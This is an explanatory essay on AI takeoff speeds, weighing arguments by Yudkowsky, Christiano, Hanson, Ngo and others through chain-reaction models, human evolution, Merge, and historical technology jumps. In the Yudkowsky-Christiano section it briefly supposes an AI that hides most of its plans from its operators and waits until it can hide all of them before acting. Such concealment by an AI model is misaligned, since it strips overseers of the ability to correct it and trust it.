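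Both sides can therefore be correct. Learning the method is close to all-or-nothing, but how much she can do with it depends on her accuracy, which improves smoothly. A test of long sums might show almost no change on the day she learned to carry and a large change months later.

Ruthenis also thinks that outsiders would struggle to tell a weak general intelligence from a very good collection of learned skills. In 2023 Ruthenis put language models in the second group, describing them as huge trees of problem-solving templates with slots for new details. One possible test is to train an AI on everything known up to a certain date and ask it to make later discoveries. If the discoveries came soon after that date, the AI may succeed by combining ideas already in its training data. If it has to get from the science of 1940 to that of 2020, it may fail, but so would almost every human. Ruthenis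 didn't know how to choose an interval between these extremes.

If observers can't tell which side of the threshold a system is on, crossing it does not by itself cause a capability jump. Any jump must come later, as the algorithm gains resources and influence over the system's behaviour.

### A smooth parameter with a critical value

A sharp threshold can also come from a quantity that changes smoothly. One person who commented on Ruthenis's argument thought it strange to give GPT-4 a score of zero for general intelligence, and suggested a geometric series as a better analogy. Suppose that each step in a chain triggers k further steps on average. For k below 1, a single first step leads to a total of

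1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

| k | Total number of steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | no limit |

A nuclear reactor works this way, with k as the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only three steps to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety. At 1, the chain can continue forever. Whether the chain sustains itself is therefore all-or-nothing, but below that threshold the total still grows steadily as k approaches 1.

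These cases could provide a warning. If k rises by 0.1 a year from 0.5, the total goes from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and then has no limit. Someone who extended the early totals along a straight line would badly underestimate the later ones. But one divided by the total is 1 − k, which starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 a year. Anyone who plotted that would see a straight line and could predict the year it reaches zero, when the total stops having a limit.

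A chain without a limit takes time to grow. The next table shows the number of steps so far, with the first step as round one.

| k | After 30 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 26 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 35 | 2.1 million |

After thirty rounds, the three chains are hard to tell apart, though one is dying out and another is growing exponentially. Thirty rounds take two and a half years if each lasts a month, while a thousand rounds take 17 minutes if each lasts a second. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a related point about feedback in AI research. Growth can become infinitely steep at a finite date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero, so it never does with rounds of fixed length, however large the improvements become.

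For this model to apply to minds, something in thinking has to correspond to k. One candidate is the average number of further useful ideas that each new idea leads to without fresh outside help. If k is below 1, a line of thought dies out until a teacher or an experiment restarts it, while if k is above 1, the mind can keep going by itself. This is close to Ruthenis's account, in which a system becomes self-sustaining once it can build new concepts from ones it has already invented.

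Another candidate is reliability, which mattered in the fifty-step task. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it takes 1/(1 − p) steps on average to make its first mistake, which is the same formula. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time makes its first mistake at step 10 on average, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time makes it at step 100. But p can't rise above 1, so this version has no explosive phase.

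The third candidate for k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement to a mind makes possible. According to *New report*, a summary of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the key issue is what an investment in cognition yields, whether a mind can reinvest the gains to make itself smarter, and whether the process then dies out or grows explosively.

These are different quantities, and they could cross their thresholds decades apart or not at all. One critic told Ruthenis that AI research already contains feedback loops, since better AI helps researchers build better AI, and asked why a new loop inside a single system should be much stronger. Ruthenis answered that thinking is faster than experimenting, and that existing data probably contain the answers to many open questions, citing as evidence that AI had learned to predict protein folding more accurately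 than any hand-designed method. This suggests that a mind could have many rounds of new ideas before it needed new data, but it doesn't show how many further ideas each idea would trigger.

The model doesn't depend on a unified architecture either. Suppose two separate systems work on chemistry and computing, and each idea triggers an average of 0.6 further ideas in its own field and 0.4 in the other. Alone, each system would produce an average of 2.5 ideas from each starting idea, including the first, and then stop. Together they have a k of exactly 1. So specialized systems that learn from one another can reach a critical point that none of them could reach alone.

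### An invention with a date

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, defended a less mathematical version of premise 2 in 2021. He thinks of general intelligence as a discrete thing that someone can invent at a particular time. For him, it is the ability to use long chains of reasoning to bring about a chosen result in the messy physical world, as people do in science and engineering. He compared it to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, with the physical world in place of the board.

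Every invention is a leap from not having something to having it, but the effect depends on what is invented. The first version of Microsoft Word gave the world one word processor, whereas the first general reasoner would be able to do physics, drug design and electrical engineering. Bensinger cites humans as evidence that these abilities come together. People can do countless things their ancestors never needed to do, and once they could, they transformed the planet in an instant by geological standards.

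Carl Shulman, who studies the possible course of an intelligence explosion, disagreed. He expects AI progress to accelerate enormously as AI speeds up work on software and hardware, which would already explain very fast change. In his view, a secret algorithm that caused an unprecedented leap, with no weaker predecessors, would be a "separate, additional miracle" that happened to arrive at the same time. Such leaps have been rare, including in computer science, because thousands or millions of people contribute small improvements that average out.

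Suppose a leap this large occurs once a century in a typical field. If it is unrelated to the feedback, the chance that it happens in the two-year period when the feedback starts is about 2 per cent.

Bensinger replied that the two events are connected. AI research is one of many things a general reasoner can do, so inventing one would start the feedback. That would remove the coincidence, but only if the feedback can't start earlier. If narrower or weaker systems can already speed up AI research, acceleration will start without the leap, and Shulman's objection stands. Forethought lists examples from well before anyone could claim to have built a general reasoner, including a 2016 system that found better ways to train neural networks and a 2022 system that found a faster way to multiply matrices. By 2026, AI was also writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them.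 Forethought calls these examples minor, but they show that the feedback can start small.

Shulman also interprets the evolution of the brain differently. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), a transcript of an online discussion, he attributes much of the primates' advantage to better hardware. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 40 times as much, but among primates it weighs only about 13 times as much. The human cortex therefore has three times as many neurons as an elephant's, though the elephant's is twice as heavy. Shulman considers it likely, though not proven, that larger networks and better training can account for human intelligence without a new algorithm.

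Yudkowsky allowed that the decisive change in brains might have come long before humans, somewhere between the dinosaurs and the primates or birds. Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster in the discussion, asked why the corresponding breakthrough in AI should then lie in the future, when it might have been the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. An early breakthrough followed by a long period of scaling up would fit premise 1 and still produce gradual progress.

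However, Bensinger would expect a leap even if general intelligence required no new algorithm, only a larger version of a model like GPT-3. The leap would come when the model became able to reason about messy physical environments "at all". Another participant asked whether existing systems didn't already do this, if poorly. A Tesla on Autopilot deals with real roads, MuZero (a later DeepMind program) learns the rules of games for itself, and GPT-3 could write about physical situations. Bensinger did not count the first two as reasoning of this kind and thought GPT-3 was a debatable case.

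This version of the view is harder to test because it depends on where one draws the line between reasoning poorly and not reasoning at all. It also changes which premise explains the jump. If a model improves smoothly as it grows and then suddenly becomes able to transform the world, the jump comes from the relation between ability and outcome, as in the strong form of premise 5, or from a critical value. Either can produce a jump even if the algorithm was already useful beforehand.

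### Merge and the evolution of language

Linguists have had a similar argument about whether an indivisible ability must arrive all at once. Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick hold that human grammar rests on a single operation, Merge, which combines two items into a set. It can combine "the" and "book" into {the, book}, then combine that set with "bought" to get {bought, {the, book}}, and so on without limit. In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, they argued that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". They concluded that a single mutation had produced Merge by slightly rewiring the brain. The biologist Richard Dawkins similarly calls recursion, the ability to apply an operation to its own results, an all-or-nothing trick.

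Martins and Boeckx (2019) reply in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* that a simple formal description doesn't imply a simple implementation in the brain. A description of what a system computes doesn't specify which procedure the system uses or how neurons carry it out. A single formal operation could therefore require many changes to the brain and many genes. They add that the argument they reject would also imply that walking on two legs came from a single mutation, because half-bipedalism is hard to imagine.

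They also suggest that Merge itself could have evolved in two steps. The first would allow nested links between words, as in "the cat the dog chased escaped", where "the dog chased" sits inside the rest of the sentence. The second would allow links that cross, as they do in Swiss German. Crossing links require more memory and belong to a higher level in the standard classification of grammars, which has four levels, from finite-state machines at the bottom to Turing machines at the top. This classification is also a problem for Ruthenis's analogy, because a system can be much more powerful than a finite-state machine without being Turing-complete.

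Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reject the two-step account. They point out that the classification deals with words in a fixed order, whereas the sets that Merge forms have no order. They also argue that both proposed steps are Merge with an extra condition, so they are more complicated than Merge and unlikely to have come first. This is a strong reply if Merge is simply the forming of two-item sets. But Berwick and Chomsky agree that it is a fallacy to infer the number of evolutionary steps from formal simplicity in general, and that many steps came before Merge. They defend a single step only for Merge itself.

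*Why Only Us* also argued that the time in which humans supposedly acquired Merge, about 100,000 years, seemed too short for several mutations to arise and spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) tested this by calculating the probabilities under Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions. The effective population, roughly the number of people who contribute genes to the next generation, was at most 10,000 to 15,000.

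A mutation that gives its carriers an advantage of s multiplies their expected number of children by 1 + s, so s = 1 means twice as many. For one mutation to give everybody language, it first has to occur. De Boer and colleagues assume that the advantages of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, so the share with an advantage of at least s is e^(−30s). The mutation then has to spread to the whole population instead of dying out by chance. For a single mutant in a population of this size, the probability of that is close to 1 − e^(−2s/(2+s)).

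| Advantage s | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Chance that one of this size spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 20 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 8,100 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A huge mutation is about five times as likely to spread as one with an advantage of 0.1, but it is so rare that this hardly matters. De Boer and colleagues then simulated populations of 1,500, roughly the size of a group of related hunter-gatherer bands, and added up random improvements until the total advantage passed 1. By their formulas, this takes about 16 improvements on average. Almost every run included at least one fairly large step, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4, but passing 1 in a single step was extremely unlikely. Time was not an obstacle to either theory, because several mutations can spread at once.

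The figure of 30 comes from a small dataset on viruses, which may be a poor guide to humans. The data suggested a value between 37 and 53, but the researchers chose a lower one to avoid a bias against large mutations. Even at half their figure, only about one helpful mutation in three million would have an advantage of 1 or more.

A more important limitation is that the calculation assumes each small improvement is useful as soon as it appears. Anyone who believes that half of Merge is worthless will reject that assumption. The result therefore refutes the claim that there was no time for many mutations, but it does not show that Merge can be divided.

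Even if an operation is all-or-nothing, its components can develop over a long time if each is useful for something else. Better memory, for example, helps an animal find food even if the animal never forms a sentence. Similarly, AI developers could improve memory, concept learning and planning over many years because each makes existing products better, and a system might become generally intelligent only when the last of them was good enough. The size of the jump in capability at that point would depend on how well earlier systems already did the same tasks.

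## Whether useful weaker versions come first

The best-known case against premise 3 is *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback. He starts from the fact that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. So before anybody builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build one that is a little less capable. That AI would be very useful, and would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. The last step would then be small, because the world would already be using systems nearly as good.

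Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, which would be easy to notice. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

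In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a running commentary on the essay followed by a live argument, Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors but denied that they had to be useful. He thought a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology might not have even 10 per cent of the impact. One reason is that a system built on nineteen of the twenty necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability. The other is that ability need not translate smoothly into impact. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because trials and regulatory approval take up nearly all the time. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of its plans from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before it acts.

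In the notation of the first section, the first reason concerns a step in *a*, the ability of the best system, and the second concerns a step in *o*, the outcome that ability brings about. Only the first reason supports premise 3, since the second is a version of premise 5.

Christiano answered with the example of coding assistants. OpenAI had just released Codex, an early model for writing code, and he thought it was a far better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. He thought the size of a jump depends on when people build the first version of a technology. If they build it before it could have a large effect, it starts as a curiosity and becomes important gradually, over many improvements. He expected that once AI contributed about as much as people did in some field, its contribution would take about a year to double, not weeks.

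### Aeroplanes, bitcoins and proteins

Yudkowsky's favourite example was the Wright Flyer. The Wright brothers' prototypes didn't fly at all, not even 80 per cent slower, and then one day in 1903 the Flyer did. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra replied on Christiano's behalf that the first flight had no immediate effect on the travel industry, and that aircraft changed travel only after decades of investment. She expects smooth progress on measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not on those that hardly anyone works on, such as the height a person can fly.

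The later history of flight supports both of them. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, tracked the record speed for crossing the Atlantic. The Flyer flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing takes at least 1,600 miles. Aircraft kept getting faster while their range was still too short. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first nonstop crossing in 1919, their modified bomber took about 16 hours and flew at around four times the liners' record speed, a gain equal to more than a century of progress at the old rate.

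Weaker aircraft came first, and armies found them useful in war, but the speed of Atlantic travel still jumped because those aircraft were useless for crossing the ocean. Similarly, an AI that helps people write code might be no substitute for one that can run a laboratory alone, so its existence would not rule out a jump in laboratory work.

But such a jump can be predictable. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets were fast enough to make the trip.

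Yudkowsky also used Bitcoin as an example, saying that nobody had released a currency a year earlier with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. That seems right, since earlier schemes for digital cash had failed or stayed on paper. But early Bitcoin was itself a weaker version of what it became. It started running in January 2009 with nearly all of its design in place, and its first famous purchase, two pizzas for 10,000 bitcoins, came sixteen months later. A complete technology can arrive in one step and still take years to matter if its value depends on how many people use it.

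AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits premise 3 better. The first version won the field's main contest in 2018. According to Yudkowsky, only AlphaFold 2, two years later, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. Christiano accepted that it was a very large improvement, though he wasn't sure how many people had seriously worked on the methods it beat. But Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that neither version had much affected the world outside biology. AlphaFold shows that a slightly older system can be nearly useless for a narrow job that its successor does well.

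The two men also looked for future events that would help decide between their views, such as a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a proof would come before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7 per cent a year. Yudkowsky, who expected AI to do impressive things without much effect on growth, put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40 to 65 per cent. By their numbers, a proof before such growth would be at most about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so it should change few minds. Christiano had also said he didn't know where formal mathematics belonged among the useful things AI could do.

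### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most important example is our own species. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology but nowhere near 10 per cent of our effect on the planet. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can design nuclear power stations. Selection had time to add only a modest number of genes after our ancestors separated from the chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a design made for a few domains can make it capable in many others at once. If such changes exist, AI developers may come across one too.

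Christiano argues instead that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for inventing tools, doing science or building up knowledge over generations, because their lives hardly depend on these abilities. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at them without evolution favoring those changes. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even if their group gains a lot. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and constantly test for usefulness. If a simple change made their systems far more useful, they would probably adopt it early, while the systems were still weak in other ways.

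Dog breeding shows that an ability can improve quickly without a sudden jump. Wolves gained nothing from herding sheep. Once shepherds began to breed dogs for herding, the ability improved extremely fast by evolutionary standards, but each generation was only a little better than the last. Someone who compared only wolves and sheepdogs might think the ability had appeared all at once.

AI Impacts infers from Christiano's argument that if evolution had been aiming for human-like success, it should have been able to produce creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains and human-like but somewhat worse abilities. AI developers are in effect running this experiment with machines, although nobody can run it with apes.

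One critic thinks the human case still counts slightly in favour of jumps. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an online essay, compares evolution to a walker who can take only short steps across a landscape where height stands for ability. If short steps took our ancestors up very quickly, the landscape must have steep places. A developer who always looks for the steepest way up would be more likely to find them than a walker who was going somewhere else. A commenter replied that the speed may only show that evolution started to select strongly for intelligence very late, and that progress after that was fast but continuous.

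Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees several million years ago, or a few hundred thousand generations. The average change per generation was tiny, and no single generation needs to have made a leap. In AI, how sudden the same progress looks would depend on how many product releases it takes. Users will have many useful versions along the way if it takes a hundred releases, but may have almost none if it takes two or three.

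Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that the capability curve should look at least somewhat different for AI than it did for evolution, because AI developers, unlike evolution, are aiming for generality. But he thinks Christiano has shown only that the two cases differ, and has assumed without evidence that the curve for AI will be smooth.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo assessed Christiano's argument by estimating the probability of two claims. The first is that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which would mean that evolution missed an easy gain, as Christiano believes. Ngo gave this 50 per cent. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he gave 30 per cent. If the argument needs both claims to be true, and they are independent, it has a 15 per cent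 chance of being right. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the estimates were rough and the argument covers a small part of what matters. Even if this argument fails, takeoff could be slow for other reasons.

On the first question, Ngo considered why chimpanzees have no advanced culture, although their memory and social skills are quite good:

- Culture may not be much use to an animal until its other abilities are close to human. Ngo thought there was a 40 per cent chance that this was the main reason.
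- It may be useful but not directly selected for, since language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and the listener may cheat or the speaker may lie. He gave this 45 per cent.
- It may be too complicated for such an animal to evolve, and he gave this 15 per cent.

Only the lack-of-selection explanation fits Christiano's argument. If culture becomes useful or possible only after other skills have developed, better selection would not have produced good weaker versions of it, and an AI might also gain some abilities quickly once it had the necessary foundations. Ngo challenges the lack-of-selection explanation by pointing out that chimpanzees help each other in other ways, so cheating can't always prevent cooperation.

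### Culture as a threshold

Hanson also sees a threshold between chimpanzees and humans, but in culture rather than brain design. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he argued that the key human advantage was building up insights through culture, which brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Language let humans copy ideas more precisely and carry them further, and they had more use for ideas because their hands were free and they ranged more widely. Chimpanzees have some culture, but too little to pass the threshold. They also couldn't copy humans well enough to benefit from the human head start, whereas people who adopted farming or industry late still made large gains.

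A simple model shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a group invents one new skill per generation (25 years), and each existing skill passes to the next generation with probability p. If the group now has N skills, the next generation will have pN + 1 on average. The number stops growing when N = 1/(1 − p), which is the same formula as for a chain of ideas in which each triggers k more.

| Chance of passing on a skill | Average life of a skill | Skills the group can keep |
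|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 years | 2 |
| 90% | 250 years | 10 |
| 95% | 500 years | 20 |
| 99% | 2,500 years | 100 |

Going from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the number of skills, and going from 95 to 99 multiplies it by five. Ngo uses the first increase to explain why a small improvement in a species' memory or attention could suddenly make culture more useful. Group size may also matter, since a bigger group has more inventors and more people to learn from.

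In the model, every skill is equally hard to copy, which makes the change look sharper than it probably was. A young ape can learn to crack nuts by watching, but nobody learns to build a seagoing boat that way. If skills differ a lot in difficulty, each has its own threshold, and the total rises more gradually. But many skills depend on earlier ones, so a group that keeps losing the basics never learns the skills that build on them.

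Whatever the exact shape of the curve, Hanson has accepted a threshold that doesn't depend on a unified architecture. Improving any one of several separate things, such as hands, speech, memory or group size, could have carried our ancestors across it. This weakens Yudkowsky's inference that human success came from a powerful design insight. But it also weakens any argument, including Hanson's own, that a bundle of separate advantages implies gradual progress, since here such a bundle produced a very large change.

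AI is already past this threshold. Language models train on humanity's recorded culture, and developers can copy a trained model exactly. There may be a later threshold, for instance in how well AI systems build on each other's discoveries, but we can't infer from the human case where it is.

### Brain size and the archaeological record

Shulman's view that human intelligence needed no new algorithm draws on work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. By her counts, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion. Our brains also use around a fifth of the body's energy, and human children have roughly three times as long to learn before they grow up.

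Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi make a similar case from psychology in *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose From Expanded Information Capacity* (2024). Many theories attribute human uniqueness to a special ability, such as grammar or the understanding of other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the evidence for these theories mostly doesn't distinguish a special ability from a general difference in how much information a brain can process. In their view, humans differ from other animals only in how much of this capacity they have, and memory, attention and learning all share it. This is a general mechanism of the kind in premise 1, but it grows by degrees.

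The comparison with living chimpanzees also leaves out the weaker versions, because they are extinct. *Homo erectus* had a brain between a chimpanzee's and ours in size, made stone handaxes, and spread from Africa to Java. As Yudkowsky remarks, it was a slightly worse human that came before humans. Its effect on the planet was tiny compared with ours today, which fits his argument. But our own species also had little effect for most of its history, even though people already had the full human brain. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so we spent some 96 per cent of our existence as foragers.

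In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks challenged the view among archaeologists that modern behaviour appeared abruptly, in a "human revolution" about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. They found that many of the revolution's supposed signs, including blades, bone tools, fishing, long-distance trade and the use of pigment, were present in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in time and space. Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed two more decades of finds in *The Revolution That Still Isn't* (2023) and again found no single threshold. They didn't find a steady climb either, because innovations came and went at different times in different regions.

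Archaeological evidence can't rule out a sudden change in the brain, since people may have had an ability long before they left any trace of it. But in that case, the change had no quick effect that archaeologists can detect. The evidence therefore counts against a mutation that transformed human life within a few generations, but leaves open one whose benefits took a very long time to accumulate. The same two possibilities arise in the dispute over Merge.

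### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts replies to the argument that one simple algorithm would bring a leap by pointing out that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare, so simplicity can't cause them very often. It knows of no strong reason to think intelligence is simpler than any of those inventions. It would change its mind given good evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

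Its count of verified jumps had risen from five to fifteen by April 2020, when Grace reported on 38 trends. Ten of these jumps brought more than a century of progress at once. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres tall when the previous record was about 13 metres, and the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic. Grace also counted 48 less certain cases, in which the earlier trend was too unclear to make the departure from it remarkable.

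| Jumps of over a century | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Per trend per year | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% |

At 0.1 per cent a year, a given trend has about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in any decade, though someone following a hundred separate trends should expect to see about one. The annual rate is probably too low for a field that moves as fast as AI, because it includes many centuries in which little happened. The share of progress that came in large jumps is a better guide. It was about one-seventh, which is small but not negligible.

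About a third of the trends had at least one large jump, but people had suggested many of those trends because they looked jumpy, so Grace treats that figure as an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 passed a stricter test like Grace's, the share would be 8 per cent.

Jumps were also much more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or a gun's rate of fire, which had 4.6 jumps of all kinds per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. This fits Cotra's point, since a builder can greatly increase one feature by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it and lost money for years. Progress often stayed faster after a jump. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply,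 at least one of the changes coincided with a jump.

Bensinger doubted that any of this bears on AI. He argued that whether an efficient algorithm for scientific reasoning exists is a fact about computer science, and would be the same if the history of bridges had been different. Cotra replied that AI resembles bridges in one relevant way, which is that people try hard to improve both. The survey measures how often such effort produces an idea far better than the rest. She added that nobody was using the survey to predict how much AI would eventually change the world. Christiano also expects that change to be enormous.

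Both points seem right. The survey gives a reasonable starting estimate for somebody who knows nothing else about an invention, but specific evidence about AI should change that estimate a lot. A physicist in 1940 who understood nuclear chain reactions would have been wrong to predict the power of the next explosive from the history of gunpowder.

A new kind of technology might also start with a high value on some measure. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody built a series of smaller ones first. The first general AI might likewise have a lot of some valuable trait that no earlier machine had. AI Impacts answers that if a trait matters, people were already pursuing its benefits by other means. An AI that revolutionised the economy would therefore cause a jump in an older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and such jumps are rare. Nuclear weapons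 come close to being a counterexample. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Hanson proposed citations as another kind of evidence. If AI research advances in unusually big lumps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. A study of many disciplines divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and found that most fields then follow the same lognormal distribution, in which a few papers get far more citations than average. Hanson expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields, and offered the comparison as a test that could prove him wrong.

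Citations provide only modest evidence that AI research resembles other research, and little evidence of how far a single discovery could raise capability. Researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite, which could produce the same curve in every field whatever the true size of the discoveries. Hanson recognised that citations might also depend on a paper's rank within its field, in which case the best paper would get about the same share whether it was slightly or vastly better than the second. He suggested looking at the value of patents as well.

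### When effort fails to smooth progress

AI Impacts made the economic case against premise 3 with its example of a faster gun, which reaches buyers early but at a much higher price. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a system becomes able to do a job for which a person charges £50, but using the system for that job costs £400. If the cost halves every year, the system will match the person's price after three years and save the customer £25 after four. The benefit would arrive later and in stages, even though the system gained the ability all at once.

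But effort can't smooth out a gain that nobody foresees, as happened with high-temperature superconductors. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. From 1911 the record temperature rose slowly, and a theory published in 1957 seemed to rule out anything above about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found that an unexpected type of material, a ceramic, superconducted at about that limit. The next year a related material worked at over 90 degrees. Earlier spending could not have made this rise gradual, because nobody knew such materials were possible. The Manhattan Project is a milder example. By the time physicists realised that a nuclear bomb was possible, it was already worth spending about $23 billion in today's money to build one as fast as they could.

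People may also not make a possible improvement because few want it. During the First World War, the German army built the Paris Gun, which could fire a shell 25 miles high when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time, but the gun was inaccurate, wore out its barrels and served mainly to frighten Parisians.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over a similar case in AI. In 2021, EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play, and scored nearly three times as high as the previous best system. By one estimate, DeepMind's MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Researchers had been discussing a key idea in the method since about 2018. Yudkowsky saw the result as a large jump at the frontier of AI research. Christiano was not very surprised, because few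 people had worked on learning these games quickly and the skill had almost no commercial value. He estimated that progress on the task had been fourfold, twofold and fourfold in three successive years.

Christiano agreed, however, that his view depends on powerful AI coming from a crowded field. He expected it to come from work that attracted far more effort than language models did in 2021. He said an important application built on a clever insight from a neglected area would seriously challenge his view. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the decisive line of research had to be the popular one. By 2026 the main line of AI development was far more crowded than in 2021, which makes a forgotten improvement to it less likely but does not address the possibility that the missing idea lies elsewhere.

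Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much improvement a single overlooked idea can bring. Christiano read the original 2017 transformer paper as showing that the transformer matched earlier translation systems with about a hundredth of the computing power for English to German and about a tenth for English to French. He did not expect gains that large to keep coming, and said that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever idea that helped as much as quadrupling the computing power. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's.

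Ngo thinks that researchers can overlook important ideas for a long time. Many gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique in 1969, and returned only much later. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen a species with culture would have predicted how much culture could do for chimpanzees. AI developers have the advantage of knowing about humans, but they still don't know exactly how human intelligence works.

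AI developers also don't select for usefulness as directly as Christiano's argument suggests. They train systems on whatever they can measure, such as predicting text or passing tests, in the hope that the result will be useful for other things. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and general intelligence came as a by-product. If the most valuable abilities in AI also arise as by-products of training for something else, they could appear abruptly even with many developers competing. Unlike evolution, however, developers would deliberately test the trained systems, keep the useful ones and build on them.

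Ngo adds that an idea could matter more if people find it late. In older AI systems, a good insight often replaced computing power by encoding knowledge about a particular task. More recent insights tend to help systems use computing power, so they become more useful as computing power grows. If a field overlooks such an idea for ten years while computers become much cheaper, the weaker versions that could have come first will never have existed, and the first systems to use the idea will benefit from ten years of hardware improvements.

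## Spare compute, fast learning and self-improvement

Premise 4 depends on overhangs, such as hardware that accumulates while researchers overlook an idea. Whoever finds a new general algorithm still needs computers to run it, something for it to learn from, and time to fix its faults. Capability can jump only if all three are available at once.

Alexander (2026) notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercial success based on it, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up computing power. Now that they have done so, if somebody invents an equally important method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain.

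Suppose a data centre takes 90 days to train a language model, and a new method gets equally good results with a thousandth of the computing power. The data centre could then train an equally capable system in about two hours, if the work divides well among its chips, or test a thousand versions of the design in 90 days. It could also spend the whole 90 days on a single system, which would be far more capable if the method keeps improving with scale.

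Alexander nevertheless expects a new method to continue the old trend. Laboratories have little reason to take a risk on one while language models still improve with more computing power. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have, and then progress at about the old rate from where it stopped. The same spare computing power would be available whether the trend continued or capability jumped. Capability jumps only if the new method, at the scale already available, does much better than language models did.

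Developers can also copy a finished system onto every suitable chip they own. AI Impacts replies, using its audio player example, that copying makes a jump larger but does not create one. A company might have enough chips to run a million copies. If the new system does a job 5 per cent better than the old one did on the same chips, the company's output rises by 5 per cent. If no earlier system could do the job at all, output goes from nothing to the work of a million copies. The company makes the same number of copies either way, so the difference between the two cases must come from premises 2 and 3.

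### Paying once for every task

A general system can also speed up automation by spreading its cost over many tasks. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks to automate and developers spend $1 trillion a year. If each task needs its own $1 trillion system, they automate one task a year for a century.

Now suppose developers can build a general system for $999 billion and adapt it to any task for another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion and takes a year. The other 99 together cost $99 billion and take 36 days, which brings the total to $1.099 trillion. Companies do roughly this with large language models, which they train once on a broad range of text and then adapt cheaply to particular jobs.

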